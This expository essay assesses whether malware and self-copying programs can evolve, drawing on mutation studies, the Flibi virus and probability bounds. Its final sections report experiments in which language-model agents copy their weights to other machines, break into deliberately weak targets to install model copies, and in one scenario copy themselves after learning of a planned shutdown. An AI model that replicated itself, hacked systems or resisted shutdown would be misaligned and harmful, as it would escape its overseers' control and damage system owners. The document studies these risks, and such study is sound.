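Iliopoulos and colleagues cite Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002) for both of their figures. But *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* did not measure x86 code, and its text does not give a range of 10 to 40 per cent. It reports that almost all changes were harmful in two other languages. In redcode, a simplified machine language from earlier experiments with self-copying programs, over 99.7 per cent of changes to code that ran were harmful. In Avida, a system for studying evolution in small programs, only 0.5 per cent of the possible changes to a hand-written starting program were neutral or better.

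The estimate by Iliopoulos and colleagues was reasonable because Redcode resembles x86 in relevant ways. But they extrapolated it from other languages, and later measurements suggest that it was too low for most native code.

### What ordinary software tolerates

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to copies of 22 programs, ranging from sorting routines of about 30 lines to an audio encoder of 59,000 lines. Each change deleted, duplicated or swapped whole statements in the source code, or whole instructions in the assembly code (machine code written in readable form). A changed copy counted as neutral if it compiled and passed all the program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changed copies were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

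Weak tests could inflate such a result, so the researchers changed only code that the tests ran, and counted variants only once if they compiled to the same program. The average was still 26.7 per cent for four sorting routines with complete tests. It was 43.7 per cent for production software, whose tests covered much less of the code. Poor testing therefore probably explains part of the overall average but not most of it. The researchers also examined 35 neutral variants of one sorting routine by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed from the original only in the spaces they printed.

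Program size doesn't explain the gap between these results and half a per cent. The sorting routines had 170 to 233 lines of assembly code, perhaps not many more than Slammer, yet they tolerated 21 to 26 per cent of changes to that code. A compact virus is probably more fragile than a sorting routine of the same length, because its author has removed everything the program didn't need, while a compiler leaves in a lot of redundancy.

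Whether a random change breaks a program depends partly on the kind of change. Schulte and colleagues moved complete, valid instructions around, and the assembler then recalculated the addresses. By contrast, a flipped bit in a finished program can make an instruction invalid, point it at the wrong place in memory, or change its length. If the length changes, the processor may misread the code that follows, because x86 instructions vary in length and have no end marker.

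The two groups also had different standards for a working program. When Schulte and colleagues required variants of one sorting routine only to compile and run without crashing, 84.8 per cent passed, compared with about 27 per cent under the proper tests. Ofria and colleagues required a variant to copy itself at least as well as its parent, because slower copiers soon died out in competition. The standard for a worm falls somewhere between these. A variant that spreads at half speed still works, and one without its payload may spread normally, but one that makes defective copies fails even if it never crashes.

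One small experiment measured random bit changes in a self-copying x86 program. Sperl (2010), in *Taking the redpill*, analysed Gloeobacter violaceus, a 2005 program that altered its own copies at random. After several hundred generations, he compared how often changes appeared in its working code and in its padding, the unused bytes where a change does no harm. He found 10 changes in 683 bytes of code and 284 in 2,229 bytes of padding, which gives

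(10 / 683) / (284 / 2,229) ≈ 0.115.

If changes occurred equally often in both regions, the code tolerated about 11.5 per cent of them. Ten changes are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is more than 20 times half a per cent and falls just inside the range that Iliopoulos and colleagues considered evolvable. Native code is therefore fragile, but probably less so than they thought.

### Tolerating change and gaining abilities

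Schulte and colleagues also tested how far neutral changes could accumulate. They started with a sorting routine, made random changes, kept 100 variants that still worked, changed those again, and continued for 250 rounds. The final versions still sorted correctly and tolerated further change better than the original.

A single lineage with a neutral fraction of 0.26, the value for that routine, would survive 250 unsupervised changes about once in 10¹⁴⁶ attempts. The researchers needed only about four attempts per step, or roughly 1,000 per lineage, because they discarded each failure and tried again from a working version. A population of worms could do the same without supervision if working copies multiplied fast enough to replace the broken ones. The figures in the table are therefore far too pessimistic for a large population under selection.

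Some neutral variants also fixed bugs. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral variants per program, without using the bugs to guide the search. In eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed a planted bug. In total, 207 of the 55,000 variants (0.4 per cent) did so.

This is encouraging for software repair, but a bug fix only restores what the program was already supposed to do. One bug that no variant fixed was a call to the wrong function. Fixing it would have required finding the right function elsewhere in the program, with exactly the right inputs. It would be harder for random changes to give a worm a new way into computers, because the worm's own code is unlikely to contain the missing part.

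### Languages built for evolution

The first attempts to evolve self-copying programs used redcode, a language in which random changes easily broke programs. In 1990, Steen Rasmussen created CoreWorld, a simulated computer in which the instruction that copied data sometimes made mistakes. Each of redcode's ten instructions took two addresses, and a random change to an instruction or an address seldom left a sensible combination. A broken program could also overwrite hundreds of its neighbours before it died, and the populations died out.

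When Ofria and colleagues ran a version of redcode inside Avida, where programs had protected memory, the populations survived but hardly adapted. The researchers saw no beneficial change after the first 70 generations in any of 100 runs, each lasting at least 2,000 generations.

Tom Ray's Tierra, which he described in 1992, protected programs' memory and removed fixed addresses. Two of its 32 instructions did nothing except serve as markers, and a program jumped to another part of its code by searching for a pattern of them. If an accident inserted an extra instruction before the target, the program could still find it, whereas a fixed address would have pointed to the wrong place. Programs in Tierra became better at reproducing, and some became parasites on others.

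Avida, which Adami and others developed soon afterwards, gave each program its own place on a grid. Programs that performed logical operations on numbers received extra processor time, so they copied themselves faster. Ofria and colleagues compared five instruction sets in Avida, with 100 runs of each, using this measure of robustness:

f = N / ((D − 1) ℓ).

N is the number of neutral or beneficial single changes, D is the number of instructions in the language, and ℓ is the program's length. A 100-instruction program in a 28-instruction language has 27 × 100 = 2,700 possible single substitutions. With the starting program's robustness of 0.005, only 13 or 14 of them would be harmless.

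Evolution raised the robustness of the populations well above that level. The researchers blamed the low starting value on "clumsy human design". The low value did not prevent evolution, presumably because enough copies had no harmful change to keep the population going. A hand-written worm with an equally low neutral fraction might also become more robust if it had as many generations and as steady a supply of changes.

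Small differences in the programming language had large effects on how well programs adapted. Without markers, programs had to store their own length as a number, so they rarely grew or shrank, and they adapted poorly. Populations also adapted less well when the language had 84 instructions instead of 28, even though the extra instructions added no new functions. The researchers attributed this to a smaller chance that a random substitution would improve a program.

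Self-copying programs can also arise in such systems without an ancestor. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) reports that some random sequences of Avida instructions copy themselves, and that how common they are depends on the instruction set. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random programs in several simple languages and let them interact and modify one another, without rewarding any goal. Self-copying programs tended to appear, even without background mutation, but the researchers never saw one in a very minimal language where self-copying was possible. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), random programs developed both self-copying and the ability to solve polynomial problems over a million rounds. The system never copied programs itself, but it did supply mutation and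 let successful solvers interact more often. All of these programs are emergent replicators, but they needed short programs, simple instructions and a system that ran whatever code was present. In the 2024 and 2026 experiments, programs could also overwrite one another. An ordinary computer normally keeps programs out of each other's memory and does not run random data.

### Getting around the PC's machine language

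Virus writers can't change a PC's instruction set, so an evolving virus has to work around it. Iliopoulos and colleagues considered an evolvable language for viruses but thought designing one would be daunting. They instead proposed an "evolutionary function", a part of the virus that would sometimes add a working piece of other software on the same computer to the next generation. They expected these additions to break the virus far less often than random changes would.

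They described this as a theoretical model and did not build or test it, so its neutral fraction is unknown. They also acknowledged that evolution might mostly produce harmless forms, and that the varied descendants might still share features that scanners could detect. A borrowed function can still fail if it gets the wrong inputs, as the unfixed bug in the experiment by Schulte and colleagues suggests.

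Sperl designed a language that a small translator converts into x86 instructions when the program runs. He modelled it on the genetic code, in which 64 combinations of three DNA letters stand for only 20 amino acids, so some changes to the DNA have no effect. In his language, each byte stands for one instruction, but there are 256 possible bytes and only 49 instructions, so several bytes can stand for the same instruction. Instructions are also separate from the values they work on, as in Tierra and Avida.

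He estimated the robustness of this code at 0.424, nearly four times his figure for x86. He used a padding density of 0.092, but his data give 0.062, which would raise the estimate to about 0.6. Either way, the language seems to tolerate change much better than x86 does.

The experiments relied on separate "guard" programs that closed error messages, stopped endless loops and killed three-quarters of the population whenever more than 350 copies were running. In the first long run, a mutation disabled one program's instruction for making mutations. That program's descendants were all identical, none of them broke, and within hundreds of generations they had replaced everything else. Natural selection had favoured a program that stopped evolving, and Sperl then added a guard that deleted clones. Selection might likewise favour copies of PROMPTFLUX that stopped their hourly rewrites.

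In a later paper, Sperl (2011), in *Imitation of Life*, wrote that natural copying errors on computers are negligible, so a program has to supply its own mutations. To find out how many it could stand, he used a 20,480-byte program that made three offspring. The critical rate, above which the population died out, was between one change in 9,001 bytes and one in 11,003, or about 1.9 to 2.3 changes per copy. If λ is the average number of changes and harmful changes are the only cause of death, the expected number of surviving offspring is

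3 e^(−λ(1 − f)).

This equals 1 at the critical rate, which gives a neutral fraction of about 0.41 to 0.52. That agrees well with his earlier estimate, although unused space in the file could have raised it.

Sperl also gave his programs 100,000 random bytes that the translator ignored until a mutation switched part of them on. Several programs ran such stretches without harm. The longest had 33 instructions, and another successfully called a Windows function. He reasonably took this as evidence that large changes were realistic, but none of these changes gave a program an advantage.

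### What Flibi's mutations did

The virus Flibi used Sperl's language, and Sperl later cited two of Ferrie's articles about it as analyses of his own program. According to Ferrie, each byte of a new copy had a 0.02 per cent chance of having one bit flipped, or one flip per 5,000 bytes. This is about twice the critical rate in Sperl's test. A virus the size of Sperl's test program would have about four flipped bits per copy, and given the neutral fractions above, only 9 to 14 per cent of copies would survive them. Flibi also swapped neighbouring blocks of code and, about one time in five, deleted up to 32 bytes.

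Ferrie found that these mutations were often lethal, partly because they could change the file's header, which Windows needs to run the program. In *Flibi*, a follow-up article that May, Ferrie (2011) considered what changes to the other parts would do. Changing one byte of the virus's code might produce a different instruction, and changing the translation table might alter what an instruction did wherever it occurred. But changing the pointer that locates the table would almost certainly be fatal. That November, in another article with the same main title, *Flibi*, Ferrie (2011) called the translator the weakest part of a new version because it was still native code.

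Flibi identified Windows functions by short codes calculated from their names, and this was its most promising source of new behaviour. Sperl estimated that a changed code would match some other real function about one time in four, whereas a changed memory address would do so about once in a million. But a different function usually expects different inputs, so most of these changes would probably crash the program or do nothing useful. Ferrie thought some new functions might emerge after "millions of computer years", but his articles do not describe any descendant that gained one.

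He expected the deletions to have a more predictable effect. Over many generations, they would remove whatever the virus could survive without, leaving a version that copied itself only to the top folder of the current drive and needed a person to run it again.

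## What decades without evolved worms can show

Nobody has reported malware that evolved new abilities in the wild, although at least one virus, Flibi, altered its own copies at random. Nobody has reported an emergent replicator on an ordinary computer either. The two cases should be considered separately because only an emergent replicator has to start from programs that do not copy themselves. How much the lack of reports shows in either case depends on how often the event should have happened by now and how likely people were to notice it.

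### What researchers expected

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to predict whether malware would evolve. Spafford wrote in 1994 that no computer virus evolves in the usual sense of the word. He thought someone could conceivably program one that did, but that it would be many orders of magnitude larger than most programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. He doubted that enough machines could run it for it to evolve.

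Spafford was wrong about the size, since Sperl's test program altered its own copies and took up only 20,480 bytes. But Spafford meant a change in what a virus does, and none of the changes that Sperl found gave a program an advantage. His main claim has therefore held up better than his reason for it. His review also describes an exception to his statement that programmers are the only source of change. Two strains of a Macintosh virus could interact to produce infections unlike either parent. The offspring were usually "sterile", which implies that a few could reproduce.

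Agapow (1996), in *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, addressed the standard objection to virus evolution, that a random change almost always breaks a working program. He studied how closely sequences of working code on Sun Unix machines resembled one another, since a few accidents could turn one working sequence into another if the two were nearly the same. He concluded that programs were far less brittle than people expected and that existing viruses could feasibly evolve, but that a virus was still unlikely to evolve from nothing.

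The experiments by Schulte and colleagues later supported him on brittleness, and no known case contradicts him on viruses that start from nothing. Three decades without a known evolved lineage are strong evidence that such evolution isn't inevitable, at least on any timescale that matters to a computer's owner. They are weaker evidence that it isn't feasible, because it could be feasible and still need more generations than real outbreaks provide.

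Chess predicted that people would keep writing the most significant new viruses intentionally, and that accidental changes would add many more viruses to the total. Both predictions came true. The outcome was not obvious when he wrote, because accidents were then producing dozens of NPAD variants.

The warning from Iliopoulos and colleagues is harder to test because it was conditional. They predicted that detection based on behaviour would quickly become ineffective if malware could evolve, but they thought nobody had yet built malware that could, so the absence of evolved malware does not refute the prediction. A much better test would be to build malware designed to evolve and see whether it does. Flibi is a partial test at best, because it relied on random changes to its own code, whereas Iliopoulos and colleagues had recommended borrowing whole working functions from other programs.

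Antivirus companies tended to be more dismissive. In *The Evolution Theory of Malware and Our Thought*, a presentation from the Chinese company Antiy Labs, Seak concluded that malware "has no tendency to evolve by itself". Seak counted the people who write and modify malware as part of its line of inheritance. The MS-DOS virus Jerusalem had 354 variants, and Seak attributed the wide spread of viruses in that period to people publishing disassembled code.

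### Four explanations for the absence

Unplanned replicators may be rare in every medium, or ordinary software may be an especially poor medium for them. Defences and routine shutdowns may remove them before they spread. They may also have occurred unnoticed. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about artificial systems and the accidental macro variants.

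| Explanation | What else we should find | What the macro viruses suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in every medium | No self-copying among random programs, even in systems that suit it | Nothing about origins, since every known macro virus had a designed ancestor |
| Ordinary software is a poor medium | Replicators in friendlier systems, and accidental variants mainly in tolerant languages | Support, because accidents were common in Word 6 and rare in compiled code |
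| Early removal | Small local cases that soon disappear | Some support, because scanners apparently wiped out many local variants |
| Nobody noticed | Unrecognised cases in old collections | Evidence against many missed macro lineages in the 1990s |

Experiments with artificial systems are strong evidence against the idea that unplanned replicators are rare everywhere. In *Computational Life*, self-copying programs tended to appear among random ones in several simple languages. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes an earlier case, in which the computer scientist Koza noticed that a random search through Lisp programs could find self-replicating ones. Researchers chose these systems partly because they seemed promising, so the results show that unplanned replicators aren't rare in some media, but they don't show that this is true of most media.

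Macro viruses are the best evidence that the medium matters. In Word 6, accidental corruption produced a great many working variants. After Office 97 replaced it, people went on using Word and catching macro viruses, but corruption stopped producing new variants. However, Word 97 also made far fewer copying errors, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a less tolerant medium from the effect of fewer accidents.

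No macro virus is known to have arisen without a designed ancestor even in Word 6, where a single line of a macro could do the copying. Ordinary software has another obstacle because copying a program and running the copy are separate steps. A backup program may well copy its own file along with everything else, but the copy does nothing until somebody runs it. Spafford pointed out that users also generally control or watch the copying that backup programs and other common software do. A replicator would have to arise where a machine runs the copies automatically.

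The best evidence on early removal comes from *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, in which Kephart and White of IBM followed a large, stable population of PC users for several years and recorded each virus incident as it occurred. They counted a virus's entry from outside and all the infections that followed as one incident. While the users' organisations were introducing antivirus software, training and central reporting, an average incident infected 3.4 PCs. In 1991, when these measures had been in place for some time, the average was 1.6.

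If each infected PC infects R others on average, and R is less than 1, an outbreak that starts on one PC eventually reaches

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Averages of 3.4 and 1.6 infected PCs per incident correspond to values of about 0.71 and 0.38 for R, the average number of PCs that each infected PC goes on to infect. These values are rough because Kephart and White also counted incidents in which someone caught the virus before it infected any PC, but they suggest how much defences shortened lines of descent. The expected number of infections at the fifth step, R⁵, falls from about 0.18 to less than 0.01, so a variant in an organisation with the lower average had almost no chance to change repeatedly.

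The rest of the world was less protected. Kephart and White saw stable or rising numbers of incidents from many viruses, which indicated that each infection outside their population led to at least one more on average. Incidents of Stoned, one of the two most common viruses of 1991, were rising. Defences therefore can't explain why nobody has seen an emergent replicator that spreads as well as Stoned, but they might easily explain why nobody has seen one that spreads poorly, as a replicator that nobody designed probably would.

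Chance also removes many new replicators, including ones that spread well. White, in *Getting Lucky*, recalls that around 1990 he could not understand why many viruses that spread well in IBM's laboratory never appeared in real incidents. Some were trivial variants of viruses that did appear. Chess suggested that the successful ones had been lucky, and the three IBM researchers came to agree after studying models of epidemics. A new virus begins on one machine, and if the owner reformats the disk because the computer is behaving strangely, the virus is gone without anyone having known it was there.

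Improved variants face the same risk. Suppose each copy of an accidental variant makes 1.2 successful copies on average, and the successes occur independently and at random. The chance q that its line eventually dies out is the solution below 1 of

q = e^(−1.2(1 − q)),

which is about 0.69. More than two thirds of such variants would disappear, although each was good enough to keep spreading. A few useful accidents could therefore have happened in real outbreaks and left no trace.

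The remaining explanation is that people missed cases that did leave a trace. This seems unlikely to have happened on a large scale with macro viruses in the 1990s. Muttik, Chess and Bontchev recorded variants that differed from their parents by garbage in a payload, a missing macro or a few blank lines. Analysts who noticed such small changes would probably have noticed a family that kept gaining new ways to spread. Analysts' records of compiled malware are much sparser, and the number of files has since grown enormously.

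### The highest rate consistent with no cases

A standard calculation gives the highest rate at which an event could plausibly occur when nobody has seen one. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same small chance p of producing a case. The chance of no case at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which n independent trials would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no cases. That chance is about e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of no cases would be below 5 per cent.

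Suppose that the world's computers, phones and other devices have run for 50 billion device-years in total. This number is only an illustration, and nobody has made an exact count. The upper bound on unplanned replicators is then 3 in 50 billion per device-year, or

(3 / 50 billion) × 10 billion = 0.6

cases a year across 10 billion devices, which is one every 20 months. That may seem high for something nobody has ever seen. But 50 billion device-years is only five years of use for 10 billion devices, so most of the exposure is recent. A bound is also not an estimate, and the true rate could be a thousand times lower or zero.

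The calculation treats device-years as independent and alike, but billions of devices run the same few operating systems. If the main uncertainty is whether a type of software allows unplanned replicators at all, another billion copies of the same system add little information. If we instead count 100 substantially different environments, such as operating systems, scripting languages and document formats, and none has produced a case, the upper bound on the share that would do so is about 3 per cent. Neither way of counting is clearly right, and the difference between the two results is the main reason not to take the device-year figure too literally.

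### The chance that someone would have noticed

The bound of 0.6 a year also assumes that someone notices every case. If people notice only a share d of cases, the bound rises to 3/(nd). That share depends on whether a replicator survives long enough to be found, as well as whether anyone recognizes it, because nobody can report one that was erased when a disk was reformatted.

White reported that fewer than 5 per cent of the more than 10,000 PC viruses known by July 1997 had appeared in real incidents during the previous year. This is not a survival rate, because many of the others may never have left their authors' machines. But if only one new replicator in 20 lasted long enough for anyone to see it, the bound would rise from 0.6 to 12 a year.

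The same share determines how strongly the absence counts against a rival hypothesis. Suppose someone believes that the conditions of the past few decades should have produced three unplanned replicators. If people notice each with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that they notice none is

e^(−3d).

Under the hypothesis that such events essentially never happen, the probability of no sightings is 1. The last column of the table assumes equal prior odds for the two hypotheses. All the inputs are illustrative.

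| Share of cases noticed | Upper bound per year, 10 billion devices | Chance of no sighting if three cases were expected | Remaining probability of the rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 6 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.22 | 18 per cent |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.74 | 43 per cent |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.97 | 49 per cent |

The absence of evolved worms nearly eliminates the hypothesis of three cases if detection is good, but is only weak evidence against it if detection is poor. Even with poor detection, the absence is strong evidence against frequent events. If the rival hypothesis predicted 30 cases and people noticed a tenth of them, the chance of no sightings would be e⁻³, or 5 per cent.

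Independence matters here as well, because analysts who fail to recognise one authorless program may fail to recognise all of them for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that analysts would miss every case and a 90 per cent chance that they would catch every one. The average share noticed is still 0.9, but the chance of no sighting when three cases were expected is

0.1 + 0.9 e⁻³ ≈ 0.14,

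twice the figure in the table. Even if the rival hypothesis predicted thousands of cases, the chance could not fall below 0.1. So it matters more whether analysts would recognise an authorless program than how many files they examine.

The number of files has grown far beyond what people can read. In the early 1990s, according to Spafford, as many as several dozen new MS-DOS viruses appeared each week, few enough for a laboratory to examine individually. *A close look at a daily dataset of malware samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2019) reports that one security company can collect more than a million unique files a day, and that human experts examine only a tiny fraction of them. Examining a million files at ten minutes each would take about 21,000 people working an eight-hour day.

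Many of those files are harmless or are disguised copies of the same program, so the number of new viruses is much smaller. Companies therefore process the files automatically, and Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues discuss grouping them by behaviour so that people can check the groups. An accidental variant that behaves like its parent would be placed in its parent's group, where people would have little reason to examine it. *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) still describes the growing volume and variety of malware as a substantial challenge for automated analysis.

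Even when virus collections were small, the rules for counting viruses hid the smallest accidental changes. Kephart and White generally counted two viruses as different only if at least several bytes did not match. A virus with one flipped bit therefore counted as the same virus as its parent, however much better or worse it spread. The rule was sensible for people who wanted to know which viruses to defend against.

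An emergent replicator would be easier to notice in some respects. It would belong to no known malware family, so it would be harder to mistake for another variant, and if it spread quickly, it would slow down machines and networks as the Morris worm and Slammer did. Spafford complained that people blamed viruses for almost every computer problem, most of which had other causes. That habit must have wasted a lot of time, but it also made people more likely to investigate a program that was mysteriously copying itself. He also described integrity checkers, which record a short value calculated from each file and raise an alarm if the file changes, whether because of a known virus, an unknown one, a bug or faulty hardware. But users who get too many false alarms may ignore the warnings.

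Analysts might not recognise a program that had no author. They expect malware to have one, and failing to identify the author would not seem odd, since nobody knows who wrote Slammer. They might take a strange self-copying program for an anonymous student's unfinished experiment. Researchers accepted that accidents had produced many macro variants because they could see garbage in the code or work out the fault that caused the change, as Bontchev did with Dzt.B. A convincing case for an emergent replicator would probably require the original, non-replicating program and an account of the error that made it start copying itself.

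Iliopoulos and colleagues expected evolution to favour malware that behaved like clean software, because antivirus companies try hard to avoid false alarms. If they were right, the most successful evolved malware would also be the hardest to find, and analysts could miss every case for the same reason. But they gave no example of malware that had evolved this way. A lineage would also have to spread unnoticed through many generations before it became good at hiding, and even a well-disguised worm has to copy itself to other machines.

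People would therefore probably notice a high share of emergent worms that spread quickly across the Internet, perhaps close to 0.9. For self-copying scripts that stayed on a few office machines until somebody deleted them, 0.1 may be too high. For slightly improved variants of compiled viruses among today's files, the share could be well below 0.01. Decades without a case are strong evidence that fast emergent worms are very rare in conventional software, but weak evidence that selection never favoured an accidental change within an existing malware family.

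A long lineage that evolved in the wild falls somewhere between these. One useful accidental change could easily go unnoticed, but a virus that accumulated several new abilities would differ more and more from its relatives and probably infect more machines. Analysts would have several chances to notice it, although they might still credit the new abilities to a programmer.

### When the medium changes

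All these calculations use past exposure to estimate future risk, which works only if the future resembles the past. An estimate based on the nine years of PC viruses up to June 1995 would have been too low for macro viruses. In those years, accidents hardly ever produced working variants of viruses in machine language. Researchers discovered macro viruses the following month, and within a few years accidents had produced hundreds of working variants of them.

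More device-years of compiled viruses would not have helped the forecaster, because Word 6 made more copying errors and a larger fraction of them were neutral, leaving a working virus. A forecast based on Word 6 would in turn have predicted too many accidental variants after Office 97 appeared. Both changes happened because Microsoft altered how a word processor stored and ran small programs, and neither required a new principle of evolution.

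The record should therefore count for less when a new system changes something that kept unplanned replicators rare. The most important changes would be more errors or other variation, greater tolerance of them, or a machine that runs whatever text or code it receives. Weaker clean-up would also matter, for instance if devices ran unmonitored for years. A faster processor or a billion more phones of the same kind would increase the number of trials without changing the chance that each one produces a replicator.

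Language-model agents plausibly change several of these conditions at once, since they can follow instructions written in ordinary prose and repair broken code. For such a medium, the count of trials has to start again from nearly nothing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that agents had run for one million agent-years without an unplanned replicator, and that ten million agents were now running. The upper bound would be

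(3 / 1 million) × 10 million = 30

cases a year. To bring it down to the 0.6 a year calculated for conventional devices, those agents would have to run for five years without a case. The device-years of conventional software could count towards that total only to the extent that the same obstacles apply to agents.

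## Language-model agents that copy themselves in experiments

In an AI agent, a program usually called a harness sends text to the language model, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. The model's abilities come from its weights, billions of numbers set during training. Researchers have tested two kinds of copying with agents. In the first, an agent copies its weights and harness to another computer and starts them there, which produces a second agent that can run without the original. In the second, a passage of text spreads between existing agents because each agent's model treats the text as an instruction to send it on.

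A copied agent resembles a very large worm. One of the models in these experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. A travelling instruction is more like a macro virus, which is small and needs a copy of Word wherever it arrives. In nearly all of the experiments, researchers supplied the goal, the tools and the targets, though how much they supplied varied widely.

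### Copying to a machine that researchers supplied

A Fudan University team reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents built on two models copied themselves in more than half of the trials. eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* gives the rates over ten trials as 50 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and 90 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 32 models with ten trials each. Eleven made at least one working copy. The best two each succeeded in seven trials, and one with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three.

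The researchers gave the agent its goal in a prompt that began "Replicate yourself as a new running instance". The prompt also included login details for the target, an empty virtual machine. The agent could run commands, and its folder contained its weights, its code and scripts for starting the model. It still had to find these files, work out the order of the steps and install some software that the researchers had deliberately left off the list of requirements. A junior system administrator does roughly the same work when moving a service to a new server, so the result is good evidence that the models could do such work but weak evidence that they could escape anyone's control.

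A trial succeeded if the model and harness were both running on the new machine and answered a greeting. The copy did not have to copy itself again, as a replicator must, although the 2024 paper describes a case study with a chain of copies. Each model had only ten trials, and a model that succeeds 26 per cent of the time would fail all ten about one time in 20. Some of the 21 models that never succeeded may therefore have been able to copy themselves.

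Pan and colleagues used only models whose weights anyone can download. An agent that uses a company's model over the Internet can copy its harness but not the model, so the copy stops working if the company turns off its server.

In a separate scenario, the researchers gave an agent an unrelated task and let it discover that people planned to shut it down. They report that the agent sometimes copied itself to another machine without being told to. However, copying was a fairly obvious way to finish the task in the situation they had built.

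Two other projects gave agents more ordinary work and did not ask them to copy themselves. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), researchers had agents look after a service on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers, and watched what they did when demand rose or resources ran short. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) also tested agents under operational pressure on a Kubernetes cluster, and over half of the models tried to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* interprets such copying as the agent's own intent to replicate, but the agent may only be doing its job, since human operators routinely start more copies of an overloaded service and Kubernetes exists partly to make this easy.

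### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, divided replication into parts in its RepliBench tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises these tests as 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting them up on new computers, and keeping the copies running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families.

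The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a score above 50 per cent requires

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ > 0.5,

which any p above about 0.067 satisfies. A model could therefore pass this threshold while failing 14 times out of 15. That may be good enough for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but not for one that gets a single chance to break into a monitored system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less consistently on the others.

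The institute tested agents on each task separately and never had an agent do all of them in sequence. Air and colleagues report that the institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, and that it saw no spontaneous attempts at copying. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four 13 per cent of the time.

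*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the published tests, rated the Fudan results "weakly plausible" evidence that models can replicate autonomously and RepliBench weak evidence that they can't. The two results probably conflict less than those ratings suggest, because Pan and colleagues gave their agents a machine and an account, while RepliBench tested, among other things, whether agents could get such resources themselves. According to the review, neither project showed an agent replicating for long without help against realistic obstacles.

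### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research group, added a step that Pan and colleagues had left out by requiring agents to break into the target before copying anything to it. A prompt named the target and told the agent to get in, find login details and install a working copy of a model and its harness. The researchers built the targets, which were web applications with one easy flaw each and no defences. They stored the login details inside the application, where real websites rarely keep them. The agents had to find the flaws themselves, using general-purpose harnesses and standard Linux programs.

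In the researchers' best-known result, the success rate at installing another company's model on a weakly protected computer rose from 6 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Neither model could copy itself because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba.

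The percentages also leave out runs where the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 times in 40. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 times in 82, and its success rate falls from 33 per cent to 15 per cent if refusals count as failures.

Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, and the counts for the Claude models show where the improvement came from.

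| Runs that reached each step | Opus 4 (36 runs) | Opus 4.5 (37 runs) | Opus 4.6 (36 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the target | 36 | 37 | 35 |
| Weights copied to it | 8 | 32 | 35 |
| Model started there | 4 | 26 | 34 |
| Model answering requests | 2 | 6 | 29 |

Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, so all the improvement came after the break-in, in moving a very large set of files and getting the model to run. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the researchers linked the jump to better hacking and coding. For the Claude models, on targets this easy, the gain can only have come from better coding and system administration.

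Some open models did copy their own weights. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU), succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47. The researchers then tested whether copies of Qwen3.5-122B could break into a new target and make further copies. The success rate was 9 per cent for the second step and 6 per cent for the third, again without refusals. The researchers restarted each step from a saved copy in these tests, but in a separate demonstration nobody intervened after the start. Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, copying its weights, harness and original prompt each time. The researchers had arranged in advance for the target's name to lead to the next machine, and they stopped the chain after the third copy.

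This chain meets the definition of a replicator, because the copies made copies. The copies also inherited their goal, because each agent passed on the prompt that people had written. To keep the population from shrinking, each copy must make at least one more on average. This takes about three attempts on suitable targets at a 33 per cent success rate, and about 16 at 6 per cent. An attempt takes an hour or less, so the supply of targets matters more than time. Each target must have a flaw the agent can exploit, a powerful enough GPU and space for the weights. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

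Palisade also published a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In it, Opus made 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours, doubling every 53 minutes. According to The Decoder, the researchers call this an upper limit. One outside specialist, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, described the result as "more a worm with a planner attached", which seems about right.

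In a few runs, an agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of copying them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this. The download worked equally well, but the new copy would not have inherited any changes to the parent's weights. New copies of Mirai would not have inherited changes either, because they came from a master file.

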